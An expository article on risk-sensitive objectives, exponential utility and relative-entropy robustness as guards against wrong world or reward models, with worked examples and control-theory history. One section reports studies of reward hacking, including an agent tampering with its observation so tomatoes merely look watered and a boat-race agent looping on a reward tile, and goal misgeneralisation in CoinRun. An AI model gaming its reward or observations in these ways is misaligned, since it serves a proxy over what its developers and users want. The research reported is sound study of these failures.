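# Risk-sensitive objectives as protection against a misspecified world or reward model

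## Risk-sensitive objectives and the errors they are meant to guard against

A risk-sensitive objective ranks uncertain options by both the average and the spread of their possible outcomes. Control engineers use such objectives for systems that must avoid rare disasters, economists use them to describe investors and central banks, and reinforcement learning researchers use them to train cautious agents. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey of the field, sorts control objectives into three overlapping paradigms. Risk-neutral objectives summarise an uncertain outcome by its average, worst-case objectives summarise it by the most harmful result that disturbances within stated bounds could produce, and risk-averse objectives lie between the two.

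An agent with one kind of risk aversion chooses exactly as if it distrusted its own probabilities and planned for the worst alternative close to them. This kind of risk aversion might therefore protect the agent against errors in those probabilities, as well as expressing a preference.

Option A gives a certain reward of 5. Option B gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. B's average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so a risk-neutral agent chooses B. But the 0.1 may be an estimate, and it may be wrong. If the true probability of the loss is p, B's average reward is 10 − 30p, which is less than A's reward when p is greater than 1/6. An agent that knows the probability is 0.1 and an agent that guessed it from a few cases both calculate an average of 7, but it is not obvious that both should choose B.

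### Utility and aversion to risk

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. A utility function assigns a number to each consequence, and a probability function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each way things might turn out. For each option, the agent multiplies each utility by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the largest total.

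The shape of an agent's utility function determines its attitude to risk. An agent with a linear utility function is risk-neutral. If the function is concave, each further unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. The expected utility of a gamble then can't exceed the utility of its average payoff (Jensen's inequality), so the agent is risk-averse and would rather have 7 for sure than option B. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. For a risk-averse agent, the certainty equivalent of B is less than 7, and if it is also less than 5, the agent takes A.

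How risk-averse an agent is depends on how sharply its utility function u curves. The usual measure is −u″(x)/u′(x), which goes back to Pratt (2013), *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (a reprint of a 1964 article). For most utility functions this number changes with x, so a rich agent and a poor one evaluate the same gamble differently. Among risk-averse utilities, only exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx), has the same measure, α, at every x.

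The certainty equivalent then has a simple form. Write R for the random payoff and c for its certainty equivalent. Setting the utility of c equal to the expected utility of R gives exp(−αc) = E[exp(−αR)], and solving for c gives

c = −θ log E[exp(−R/θ)], with θ = 1/α.

This certainty equivalent is the entropic risk measure. In their textbook *Dynamic Programming*, Sargent and Stachurski (2024) prove that it never exceeds the mean of R and is strictly lower whenever R varies. Adding a fixed sum to every payoff raises the measure by the same sum, so an agent's existing wealth does not affect its choices. If R is normally distributed, the measure equals the mean minus variance/(2θ).

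The formula gives option B a certainty equivalent of 6.56 at θ = 100 and 4.03 at θ = 20. The agent switches from B to A when θ falls to about 27. The mean-minus-variance formula would give B 4.98 at θ = 20, nearly one unit too high, because it doesn't account for the long drop on one side of B's payoffs. The exact certainty equivalent approaches the average payoff, 7, which is the risk-neutral value, as θ grows without limit, and the worst payoff, −20, as θ shrinks to zero.

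### Models, policies and rewards

An agent and its task can be described with a probability model, a policy and a reward function. In an urban stormwater system with automated valves, one of Wang and Chapman's examples, the *probability model* gives the chance of each next state after each action, such as a 0.1 probability that the tank overflows if the valve stays shut tonight. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as opening the valve whenever the tank is four-fifths full. The *reward function* scores what happens, such as minus one for every cubic metre that spills. The same terms apply to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), the state is the user's prompt, the action is the response, and the reward is a score from a second model that developers fit to people's choices between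 pairs of responses.

*Relative entropy*, also called the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose the agent uses a baseline model P but does not fully trust it. The relative entropy of an alternative model Q with respect to P is the sum over outcomes x of Q(x) log[Q(x)/P(x)]. It is zero when the two models agree, and infinite if Q gives any chance to an outcome that P rules out. Raising the chance of B's loss from 0.1 to 0.2 produces a relative entropy of 0.044 with natural logarithms. This small departure cuts B's average from 7 to 4.

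### Three things that can be wrong

The probability model may be wrong about what follows from an action. Choosing the option with the highest estimated value makes this problem worse, because that option is disproportionately likely to be one whose value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option is, on average, worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

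The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose an agent can choose A or any of twenty independent gambles with B's payoffs, each of which actually loses one time in five and is therefore worse than A. If the agent looks up twenty past results for each gamble, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one gamble with two losses or fewer, which looks at least as good as B. An agent that maximises estimated value will then take such a gamble.

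*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, in a setting where no assignment can beat a random one. The usual method, which uses a fitted model both to choose the assignments and to predict their results, still reported stable employment gains of around 60 per cent. A model that is accurate on past data can still mislead because the new policy makes assignments that the old one seldom made, and the model's small biases can grow there. Even infinite data is not a cure if the model is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among the models under consideration.

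The finding is about the method of evaluation and leaves open whether refugee matching works in practice. One of the teams whose estimates Bastani and colleagues criticised has since produced new estimates without a predictive model, to provide stronger evidence for its gains. But the criticised method is common. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on it.

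The reward function may be wrong even when the probabilities are right. Suppose that B does lose one time in ten, but that the outcome the agent scores as 10 is worth only 2 to the people it works for. B's true average is then −0.2. The agent still computes 7, and further study of how often B loses will never reveal the mistake. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true reward, which nobody observes directly, from a proxy reward that stands in for it. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true reward. Early in training, a high proxy score usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then drives the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the data behind the proxy, where the two rewards diverge. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy scores well on the proxy and poorly on the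 true reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reproduced this in text versions of small grid puzzles. Several puzzles keep two scores, the reward that the agent observes and a hidden one for what the designers wanted, and the prompts did not explain the aim. In a puzzle about watering tomatoes, the agent can tamper with its view of the plants so that they merely look watered. GPT-5-mini scored higher than Qwen3-235B-Instruct on observed reward (13.26 versus 5.01) but lower on hidden reward (3.41 versus 5.01).

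A boat race in the same experiments is a more vivid but weaker example. The race rewards stepping onto arrow tiles, and GPT-5-mini stopped going round the course and stepped on and off a single tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed its laps, beat it on observed reward as well (24.07 against 9.43), so the loop was a poor way to maximise even the proxy. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between the observed and true scores widened.

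Finally, an agent can learn a different goal even when the reward function is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but ran to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin, as if it had learned to "move right". They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new surroundings but appears to optimise a reward other than the one that trained it. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

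Maximising expected value lets an agent learn the wrong goal because situations that would expose the error count only in proportion to their frequency. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows this with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, and the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour in at most 1 per cent of training levels. A policy that always pursues the substitute then loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training may well stop there. Once deployed, such an agent pursues the substitute goal with all its competence.

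Goal misgeneralisation is worth distinguishing from reward error because the two need different fixes. Some writers treat it as a kind of reward error, and Wang and colleagues list it among the terms closely related to reward hacking. But correcting the reward could not have fixed the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also distinguishes such cases from incompetence by requiring that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting but pursue another one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a training environment that fits two goals equally well may produce an agent with either.

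Improving the world model does not fix errors in the reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with separate models of how the world changes and of reward. A better world model would ordinarily make the agent more reliable, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the improvement could do harm, since the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

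Whether making an agent risk-averse protects it, or us, depends on the error. If a probability is doubtful, an agent that gives extra weight to B's loss has some margin in case the loss is more likely than it thought. If the reward is doubtful, much depends on whether the agent treats the reward as uncertain at all. In the example above, the error was in the 10, the payoff that a risk-averse agent has no reason to fear. If the goal is wrong, the 5, the 10 and the −20 are payoffs by the agent's own standard, and a choice that is prudent by that standard may be good or bad for everyone else.

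### Notation

The symbols θ, α and τ have fixed meanings from here on. θ is the penalty, per unit of relative entropy, on an imagined adversary for replacing the baseline probability model with a worse one. A larger θ means less doubt about the baseline model. α = 1/θ is the aversion to risk in exponential utility. τ sets the strength of a separate penalty on the agent's own behaviour. Developers commonly train language models to maximise expected reward minus τ times the relative entropy between the agent's policy and a trusted reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning.

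The literature is not consistent about any of this, and some of the signs run the other way.

| Work | Its letter | Meaning in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Sargent and Stachurski | θ (negative for risk aversion) | −1/θ, that is, −α |
| Sargent and Stachurski | τ | a quantile level, unrelated to τ |
| Wang and Chapman | θ (negative for risk aversion, applied to costs) | −2/θ |
| Liu and colleagues | τ | τ |
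| Wang and colleagues | β | τ |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | α | the share of training levels that can expose a wrong goal, unrelated to α |

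## Why exponential utility equals caution about nearby probability models

Nothing in the certainty equivalent under exponential utility refers to doubt: the agent works with a single probability model, P, and dislikes spread. Yet the same number comes out of a game in which the agent cares only about its average reward, and an imagined adversary may replace P with another model, Q. The adversary tries to make the average as low as possible, but must pay the agent θ for each unit of relative entropy between Q and P. In symbols,

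−θ log E_P[exp(−R/θ)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + θ KL(Q‖P) },

where E_P and E_Q are averages under the two models and KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P.

Mathematicians call this the Donsker–Varadhan or Gibbs variational formula. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits it to a 1983 paper by Donsker and Varadhan. *Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (Atar, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2020) reports that control theorists later used the formula to bound how badly a system can perform when its model is wrong, and that others rediscovered the method several times.

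### The proof

The proof takes a few lines if there are finitely many outcomes. The version here is adapted from *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues, 2022), which uses costs instead of rewards.

Let each outcome x have a positive probability P(x) and a reward R(x). Write Z for E_P[exp(−R/θ)], so that the left-hand side of the identity is −θ log Z. Now reweight P by exp(−R/θ):

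Q\*(x) = P(x) exp(−R(x)/θ) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x) = −θ log Z − θ log[Q\*(x)/P(x)].

This holds for every outcome, so it also holds on average under any model Q. The adversary's payment is θ times the average of log[Q(x)/P(x)] under Q. Adding it to both sides cancels P(x) and leaves

E_Q[R] + θ KL(Q‖P) = −θ log Z + θ KL(Q‖Q\*).

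The adversary's choice of Q does not affect −θ log Z. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, so the adversary does best by choosing Q = Q\*. The minimum is −θ log Z, the agent's certainty equivalent.

The worst-case model Q\* makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely, by a factor that depends exponentially on the reward. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* quotes a description of this as a statistical version of Murphy's law.

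### Options A and B against the adversary

Option A always pays 5, while option B pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. B's two payoffs differ by 30, so the adversary multiplies the odds of the loss by exp(30/θ). At θ = 30 this factor is 2.72, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 2.72/9 and the probability from 0.1 to 0.23. At θ = 20 the factor is 4.48 and the probability is 0.33.

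| θ | Worst-case probability of B's loss | B's average under that model | Adversary's payment | B's certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 6.09 | 0.47 | 6.56 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 3.04 | 2.20 | 5.24 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −10.72 | 10.04 | −0.68 |

The agent chooses B at θ = 30, because 5.24 is more than 5, and A at θ = 20. An agent that believed the loss probability of 0.23 in the θ = 30 row would take A, because B would average only 3.04. The cautious agent takes B because it adds the adversary's 2.20 penalty for that distortion to the average. It switches to A when θ falls to about 27, where the adversary raises the loss probability to 0.25, well above the break-even point of 1/6.

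So 0.23 is not the agent's estimate of the risk. The worst-case probabilities also depend on which option the agent is considering, as QuantEcon stresses. If the agent considers A, whose payoff is certain, the adversary gains nothing by distorting P and leaves it unchanged.

An agent that can divide its stake behaves more like one with a fixed pessimistic belief. Suppose it puts a share s into B and the rest into A, and receives either 5 + 5s or 5 − 25s. Its best share is (θ/30) log 1.8, which is 59 per cent at θ = 30 and 39 per cent at θ = 20. At that share, the adversary raises the loss probability to 1/6, where A and B have equal averages. An agent that simply believed the loss probability was 1/6 would also accept this share, since it would be indifferent among all shares.

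*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) gives the general condition for this. If the agent does equally well whether it moves before or after the adversary, its cautious choice is also an ordinary best choice under the worst-case model. The divisible stake meets this condition, with a value of 5.63 in either order. The all-or-nothing choice fails it, because at θ = 30 the agent gets 5.24 if it has to commit first and 5.63 if it can wait for the adversary's model.

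### Normal distributions and extreme values of θ

If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², reweighting by exp(−R/θ) produces another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean lower by σ²/θ. The adversary's relative-entropy penalty for this shift is σ²/(2θ), half the reduction in the mean, so the certainty equivalent is μ − σ²/(2θ). Noise lowers the certainty equivalent because moving the mean by d produces a relative entropy of d²/(2σ²), so when σ is large the adversary can move the mean a long way and still stay close to the original model.

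For other distributions, QuantEcon writes the certainty equivalent as a series in the reward's cumulants, the first three of which are the mean, the variance and a measure of asymmetry. For B at θ = 20, the mean and variance terms give 4.98, the third term subtracts 0.81, and the remaining terms bring the total to 4.03. Each term has one more factor of 1/θ than the one before, so when θ is large only the mean and variance matter much, and as θ goes to infinity only the mean matters.

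As θ shrinks, so does the penalty for distorting the probabilities. To make B's loss certain, the adversary needs a distortion of log 10, or 2.30, units of relative entropy, so for small θ, B is worth roughly −20 + 2.30θ. The exact probability of the loss hardly affects this value, because only its logarithm enters and that is multiplied by θ.

If losses have no upper limit, it may not be possible to make θ that small. For example, if a loss follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, the average of exp(loss/θ) is finite only when θ is above 10. When θ is 10 or less, the adversary can push the agent's value down without limit, so every option with such a loss gets the same value of minus infinity. If the loss has a heavier tail, such as a power law, this happens at every finite θ.

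Two applied papers disagree about relative entropy, probably because of the tails of the distributions they consider. *Distributionally robust decision-making under ambiguity* (2026), a study of water management, uses a relative-entropy penalty because it is tractable, and shows that it can handle river flows with no upper bound. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) rejects relative-entropy neighbourhoods as ill-suited to unbounded, heavy-tailed losses. It instead uses the type-∞ Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any part of the probability may move.

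### What the agent can count on if its model is wrong

The equation in the last step of the proof holds for every Q, including the true model. Since KL(Q‖Q\*) can't be negative, leaving it out gives a lower bound on what the agent will really earn on average:

E_Q[R] ≥ certainty equivalent − θ KL(Q‖P).

*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* (James, 2003) applies the same inequality, with costs in place of rewards, to a controller designed with an inaccurate model of a quantum system.

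Suppose B's loss actually has a probability of 0.2, so that the relative entropy is 0.044 and B's true average is 4. At θ = 30 the bound is 5.24 − 30 × 0.044, or 3.91. At θ = 100 it falls to 2.12 because a large θ magnifies the error term, and at θ = 20 it is 3.14 because the certainty equivalent is lower. At θ = 37 the bound equals the true average of 4, since the adversary's worst-case model then matches the true one. If someone can say in advance how large the error could be, they can choose θ to make the guarantee as strong as possible, though estimating that error from data is a separate problem.

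When the doubt concerns something the agent's choice doesn't affect, such as tomorrow's rainfall, KL(Q‖P) is the same for every option. The option with the highest certainty equivalent then also has the highest guaranteed average, however large the error is. This no longer follows if different options expose the agent to different errors, because a familiar option with a slightly lower certainty equivalent may have a much smaller error term, and so a higher guaranteed average.

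The guarantee covers only the average, so an agent that takes B can still lose 20. It also weakens quickly as the model gets worse. If B's loss has a true probability of 0.5, the bound at θ = 30 is −10.1, although the true average is −5. If the loss is certain, the bound is −63.8, which is useless because B's reward is never below −20. R is the reward the agent computes, so if that reward is wrong, the inequality still holds for the agent's own scores but guarantees nothing about what the outcomes are worth to anyone else.

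The bound also does not show that the cautious choice is better. At θ = 20 the agent takes A and earns 5, while B would have averaged 7 if the baseline was right and 5.5 if the true probability of loss was 0.15. The bound shows only that the controller's average performance will not fall below a floor, which drops as the model error grows. This is weaker than James's conclusion that a risk-sensitive controller performs well when its model is correct and acceptably when it is not. Whether the floor is high enough to be acceptable depends on the numbers.

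### A penalty or a hard limit

The agent can also let the adversary choose any model whose relative entropy from P is at most η, rather than penalizing it for relative entropy. Economists call the penalty version multiplier preferences and the limit version constraint preferences. For a single gamble, both lead to the same family of worst-case models. With the limit, the adversary also reweights P by exp(−R/θ), with θ set so that the relative entropy equals η. Here θ is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the worst-case average falls as η increases.

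But the two versions can still choose differently. A limit of 0.073 lets the adversary raise B's loss probability to 0.23, the same as under a penalty of θ = 30. The agent with the hard limit doesn't add a penalty term to B's expected payoff, so it values B at 3.04 and takes A. The agent with the penalty does add one, so it values B at 5.24 and takes B.

Hansen and colleagues prove that the two versions agree in a more limited sense. For any solution of a problem with a hard limit, there is some θ at which the problem with a penalty has the same solution. In the example, the limit of 0.073 leads to A, and so does any θ below 27. Going from a penalty to the matching limit requires that the order of moves make no difference. The divisible stake at θ = 30 meets this condition, and the adversary uses 0.021 units of relative entropy. With a hard limit of 0.021, the agent is indifferent among all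 shares, so 59 per cent is still one of its best choices but no longer the only one.

So the θ that corresponds to a given η depends on the decision. QuantEcon shows this by varying the plan. With θ fixed, the relative entropy that the adversary uses changes from plan to plan, and with η fixed, the implied θ changes.

A penalty and a hard limit lead to different choices when stakes are small. An agent with a penalty always accepts a small enough share of a gamble that is favourable under P, since the adversary barely distorts the model when little is at risk. An agent with a hard limit of 0.073 refuses even the smallest share of B, because the adversary uses its full allowance whatever the stake, and each unit that the agent moves from A into B lowers the worst-case average by 1.96. On a graph of the agent's preferences, this refusal appears as a kink where its payoff is certain.

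The two versions also respond differently to the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff is ten times larger, the agent with a hard limit makes the same choice as before. The agent with a penalty of θ = 30 now behaves as it would have at θ = 3 with the original payoffs, so it values the enlarged B at about −131 and takes the certain 50. Because θ is in the units of the reward, a designer who uses the penalty must rescale it along with the reward. The penalty is often easier to compute with, because it turns the adversary's problem into a single formula.

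### Outcomes the baseline model rules out

The adversary never considers a model that allows an outcome P rules out, because the relative entropy of such a model is infinite. Sargent and Stachurski build this restriction into their version of the identity.

The restriction matters most when P comes from data. If an agent tries B twenty times and uses the observed frequencies as its model, there is a 12 per cent chance that it never sees the loss. It then gives the loss a probability of zero and values B at 10, as a risk-neutral agent would, however small its θ. Caution gives no protection here because the adversary can only reweight outcomes that the agent has recorded.

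Giving the loss a small positive probability helps only a little. At θ = 20 the adversary multiplies the odds of B's loss by 4.48 whatever the baseline, so a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.0045. But the factor rises steeply with the size of the loss. For an outcome 300 below the alternative, it is exp(15), or about 3.3 million, and a probability of one in a million becomes 0.77. The agent's behaviour may then depend almost entirely on this tiny baseline probability, which nobody can estimate well.

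An error in the size of a loss can also fall outside the restriction. Suppose B's loss is really 25 instead of 20. B's true average is then 6.5 instead of 7, which is a small drop. But a payoff of −25 has probability zero under P, so the relative entropy is infinite and the performance bound gives no guarantee.

Hansen and colleagues accept the restriction because they want the agent to worry about models that are hard to tell apart from P with limited data, and a single occurrence of an event that P rules out would show that P is wrong. In their continuous-time setting, the state of the world follows a diffusion, a random path with an average direction (the drift) and a level of noise (the volatility). The adversary can change the drift but not the volatility, because an observer who watched the path continuously could work out its volatility almost at once. This reasoning suits an investor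 who sees prices every day, but it is less reassuring when the first observation that contradicts the model is also the disaster.

Other measures of distance avoid this problem by letting the adversary reach outcomes that P leaves out. One is optimal transport, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains as the effort of reshaping one pile of sand into another. It multiplies the probability moved from one outcome to another by some measure of how far apart the outcomes are. If that measure is the difference in payoff, changing B's loss from 20 to 25 moves a probability of 0.1 over a distance of 5, which gives 0.5. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as close together.

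### Why relative entropy, and what other distances give

The exponential comes from the logarithm in relative entropy. Write m(x) for the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of outcome x. Relative entropy belongs to a large family of distances called φ-divergences, each of which is the average of φ(m(x)) under P for some convex function φ. An adversary that minimizes expected reward plus θ times such a distance will adjust m until R(x) + θφ′(m(x)) is the same for every outcome whose probability it has not cut to zero. Otherwise it could lower this sum by shifting a little probability from one outcome to another. For relative entropy, φ′(m) is log m, so log m(x) equals a constant minus R(x)/θ, and m(x) is proportional to exp(−R(x)/θ).

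A different φ gives a different attitude to risk. The Pearson χ² divergence uses φ(m) = (m − 1)², whose derivative is linear. As long as the adversary's optimum doesn't call for negative probabilities, the agent values a gamble at its mean minus variance/(4θ), even if the payoffs are far from normally distributed. At θ = 30, the agent values B at 6.3.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction β of cases, also corresponds to an adversary. Suppose the adversary faces no penalty for changing probabilities but can't multiply the probability of any outcome by more than 1/β. It will apply the full factor to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on until the probabilities sum to one, leaving the remaining outcomes with probability zero. The agent's worst-case average is therefore its average over the worst fraction β of cases under P. With β = 0.5,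 the adversary can double the probability of B's loss to 0.2, which makes B's worst-case average 4.

Moharrami and colleagues write that CVaR does not fully capture the exponential criterion's robustness to changes in the distribution, as measured by relative entropy. That is true, but CVaR has its own guarantee against every model that respects the cap. Any such model has a relative entropy of at most log(1/β), because relative entropy is the average of log m under Q. A hard limit of log(1/β) on relative entropy therefore makes the agent at least as cautious as CVaR does, and often far more so. With β = 0.5, the limit is 0.69, and B is worth −7.3, compared with 4 under CVaR.

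Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any event. An adversary limited to a total variation of r from P moves probability r from the best outcomes to the worst. If it can only use outcomes that P allows, the agent's value is a weighted average of a CVaR and the worst payoff. Without that restriction, the adversary can move the same probability to an outcome that P rules out.

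Relative entropy is also a poor way to bound the probability of a rare event. A model only 0.5 units from the baseline can raise an event's probability from one in a million to one in twenty. For such problems, Atar and colleagues use Rényi divergence, which averages powers of the likelihood ratio and so penalizes very large ratios more. If the Rényi divergence of degree 2, which is half the logarithm of the average of m under Q, is at most 0.5, the same event can't have a probability above 0.0017. Atar and colleagues apply this to queues, where engineers often assume that service times are exponentially distributed because the calculations are easier, although data from call centres fit a lognormal distribution well. The probability of an extreme backlog is sensitive to this difference.

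## Decisions over many steps: control, reinforcement learning and the price of caution

A controller that opens and shuts valves makes a new choice every few minutes, and each choice changes the situation it faces next. An error in its probability model affects every step, and small errors can build up. The equivalence between exponential utility and caution about nearby models also holds for these problems. Control engineers studied exponential criteria over many steps for more than two decades before they used relative entropy to explain why the resulting controllers tolerate model errors.

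### From exponential utility to robust control

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, gave exponential utility to an agent in a Markov decision process, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They showed how to compute the best policy for finitely many states. If the process runs indefinitely, the certainty equivalent per step is −θ times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries are the transition probabilities multiplied by exp(−reward/θ). Wang and Chapman date the first documented solution to this problem in English to 1972.

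Jacobson (1973) solved the problem for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the standard model in control engineering. In the ordinary version of this problem, the amount of noise does not affect the best control rule. Jacobson proved that it does under an exponential criterion, and that the same rule solves a game without randomness in which an opponent pushes the system off course and incurs a quadratic penalty for each push. In 1973 this opponent stood in for the noise, and nobody had yet connected it with doubt about a probability model.

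Starting in 1981, Whittle extended this to controllers that have only noisy measurements of the state. An ordinary controller can first estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were correct. Whittle proved a similar principle for the exponential criterion, except that the estimate is shifted towards states that would lead to high costs. He also studied the case where risk aversion is so strong that every control rule has infinite cost, which he called "neurotic breakdown".

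Glover and Doyle (1988) connected this work with H-infinity control, which uses no probabilities. An H-infinity controller limits the ratio of the energy (sum of squares) of the system's errors to the energy of the disturbances that cause them. Glover and Doyle derived a formula for all the controllers that meet a given limit, and showed that the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the risk-sensitive controller. An engineer who had assumed Gaussian noise and picked a degree of risk aversion therefore also had a guarantee against disturbances of any shape.

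Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000) then put the guarantee in terms of probability models, using the relative-entropy formula to bound how badly a risk-sensitive controller can perform when the true noise distribution differs from the assumed one. In a companion paper, they showed that planning for the worst model within a relative-entropy limit reduces to risk-sensitive control with a suitable θ.

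### An adversary at every step

Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, and let V_t(s) be the certainty equivalent, at time t, of all the rewards still to come if the agent chooses as well as it can. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the agent can take the current reward outside the average and work backwards from the last step:

V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − θ log E[exp(−V_{t+1}(s′)/θ)] },

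where s′ is the next state. The second term is the certainty equivalent of a one-shot gamble whose payoffs are the values of the possible next states. Applying the one-shot identity to it gives

V_t(s) = max over a, min over q, of { r(s, a) + E_q[V_{t+1}(s′)] + θ KL(q‖P(·|s, a)) }.

The adversary now moves at every step. After seeing the state and action, it replaces the transition probabilities P with q, reweighting the next states by their values just as it reweighted outcomes in the one-shot game. The relative entropy between two models of a whole path is the expected sum of the relative entropies at each step, so the penalties at each step add up, in expectation, to the penalty on a single adversary that reweights complete paths.

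Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives 7 for certain or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Both average 7, so a risk-neutral agent doesn't care which it gets. But at θ = 20 the gamble is worth only 4.03, so the adversary raises the probability of getting the gamble from 0.5 to 0.54, and the probability of losing 20 in it from 0.1 to 0.33. The overall probability of losing 20 goes from 0.05 to 0.18, exactly as it would if the adversary reweighted all three final outcomes at once.

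*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) cites a proof that, among utility-based risk measures, only the entropic family, which is based on exponential utility, has the dynamic consistency that allows this step-by-step calculation. An agent that minimises conditional value at risk over a whole run has to keep track of its losses so far, because they affect whether the run will end among the worst few per cent. Under exponential utility, past rewards multiply the value of every option by the same factor, so the agent can ignore them when choosing.

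The choice of risk-sensitive objective can greatly affect computing time. Wang and Chapman report that a thermostat problem took 2 minutes with exponential utility and 25 minutes with conditional value at risk. For a stormwater system with two state variables and 48 time steps, the times were 10 minutes and 136 hours, although the code was not written for speed.

Over a long run, a θ that represents mild doubt about a single gamble can represent extreme doubt about a process with long memory. Take a machine that earns 10 in each period when it works, loses 20 in each period when it is down, and is down a tenth of the time. If failures strike independently in each period, this is option B repeated, and it is worth 6.56 per period at θ = 100. If failures instead come in runs of five periods on average, with the machine still down a tenth of the time, the average remains 7, but Howard and Matheson's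 eigenvalue gives a certainty equivalent of −1.48 per period. The adversary raises the chance that a working machine fails from 0.022 to 0.128 and lowers the chance of repair from 0.2 to 0.037, which keeps the machine down 78 per cent of the time. The adversary incurs only a small penalty for each change in a transition probability, but the change lowers the agent's reward for many periods.

In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) formulate this long-run game for costs. The adversary picks a new set of transition probabilities, and its penalty is the relative entropy at each state, averaged over the states that the altered system visits. This averaging lets the adversary in the machine example interfere so much, because it incurs the same modest penalty in every period and causes a loss in most of them.

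Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, brought the equivalence to machine learning. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent does not trust the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case. Osogami showed that minimising an expected exponential cost is the same as solving a robust process in which the adversary incurs a penalty based on relative entropy. He also proved that agents that reapply certain other risk measures, such as conditional value at risk, at each step behave as if the adversary incurred no penalty but had to keep the transition probabilities within fixed limits.

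### Discounting and time-dependent policies

Reinforcement learning agents usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. If risk aversion is added in the obvious way, by applying the exponential to the discounted total, the agent becomes steadily less cautious and eventually behaves as if it were risk-neutral. This happens because a gamble at time t with payoff R enters the exponent as γ^t R/θ, so the agent treats it as if the penalty were θ/γ^t, which grows with t.

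Suppose the agent chooses between a certain 5 and option B in every round, with θ = 20 and γ = 0.9. It prefers B once the effective penalty exceeds about 27. This penalty is 20 in the first round, 22.2 in the second, 24.7 in the third and 27.4 in the fourth. The agent therefore plans to take the certain 5 three times and B from then on, although the rounds are identical. But if it recalculates when it reaches the fourth round, treating that round as the first, it will take the certain 5 again.

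The asymmetry arises because exponentiating the discounted total subjects the adversary to the full penalty θ for a distortion at any date, while discounting reduces the harm that a late distortion does. Late distortions then do too little harm to justify the penalty, so the adversary stops making them.

Hansen and Sargent (1995), in *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control*, avoided this by applying the exponential to the next step's value and discounting afterwards:

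V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − γθ log E[exp(−V(s′)/θ)] }.

This discounts the adversary's penalties at the same rate as the rewards, so the game is the same at every step. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) prove in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* that if there are finitely many states, a fixed rule mapping states to actions is then optimal for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents.

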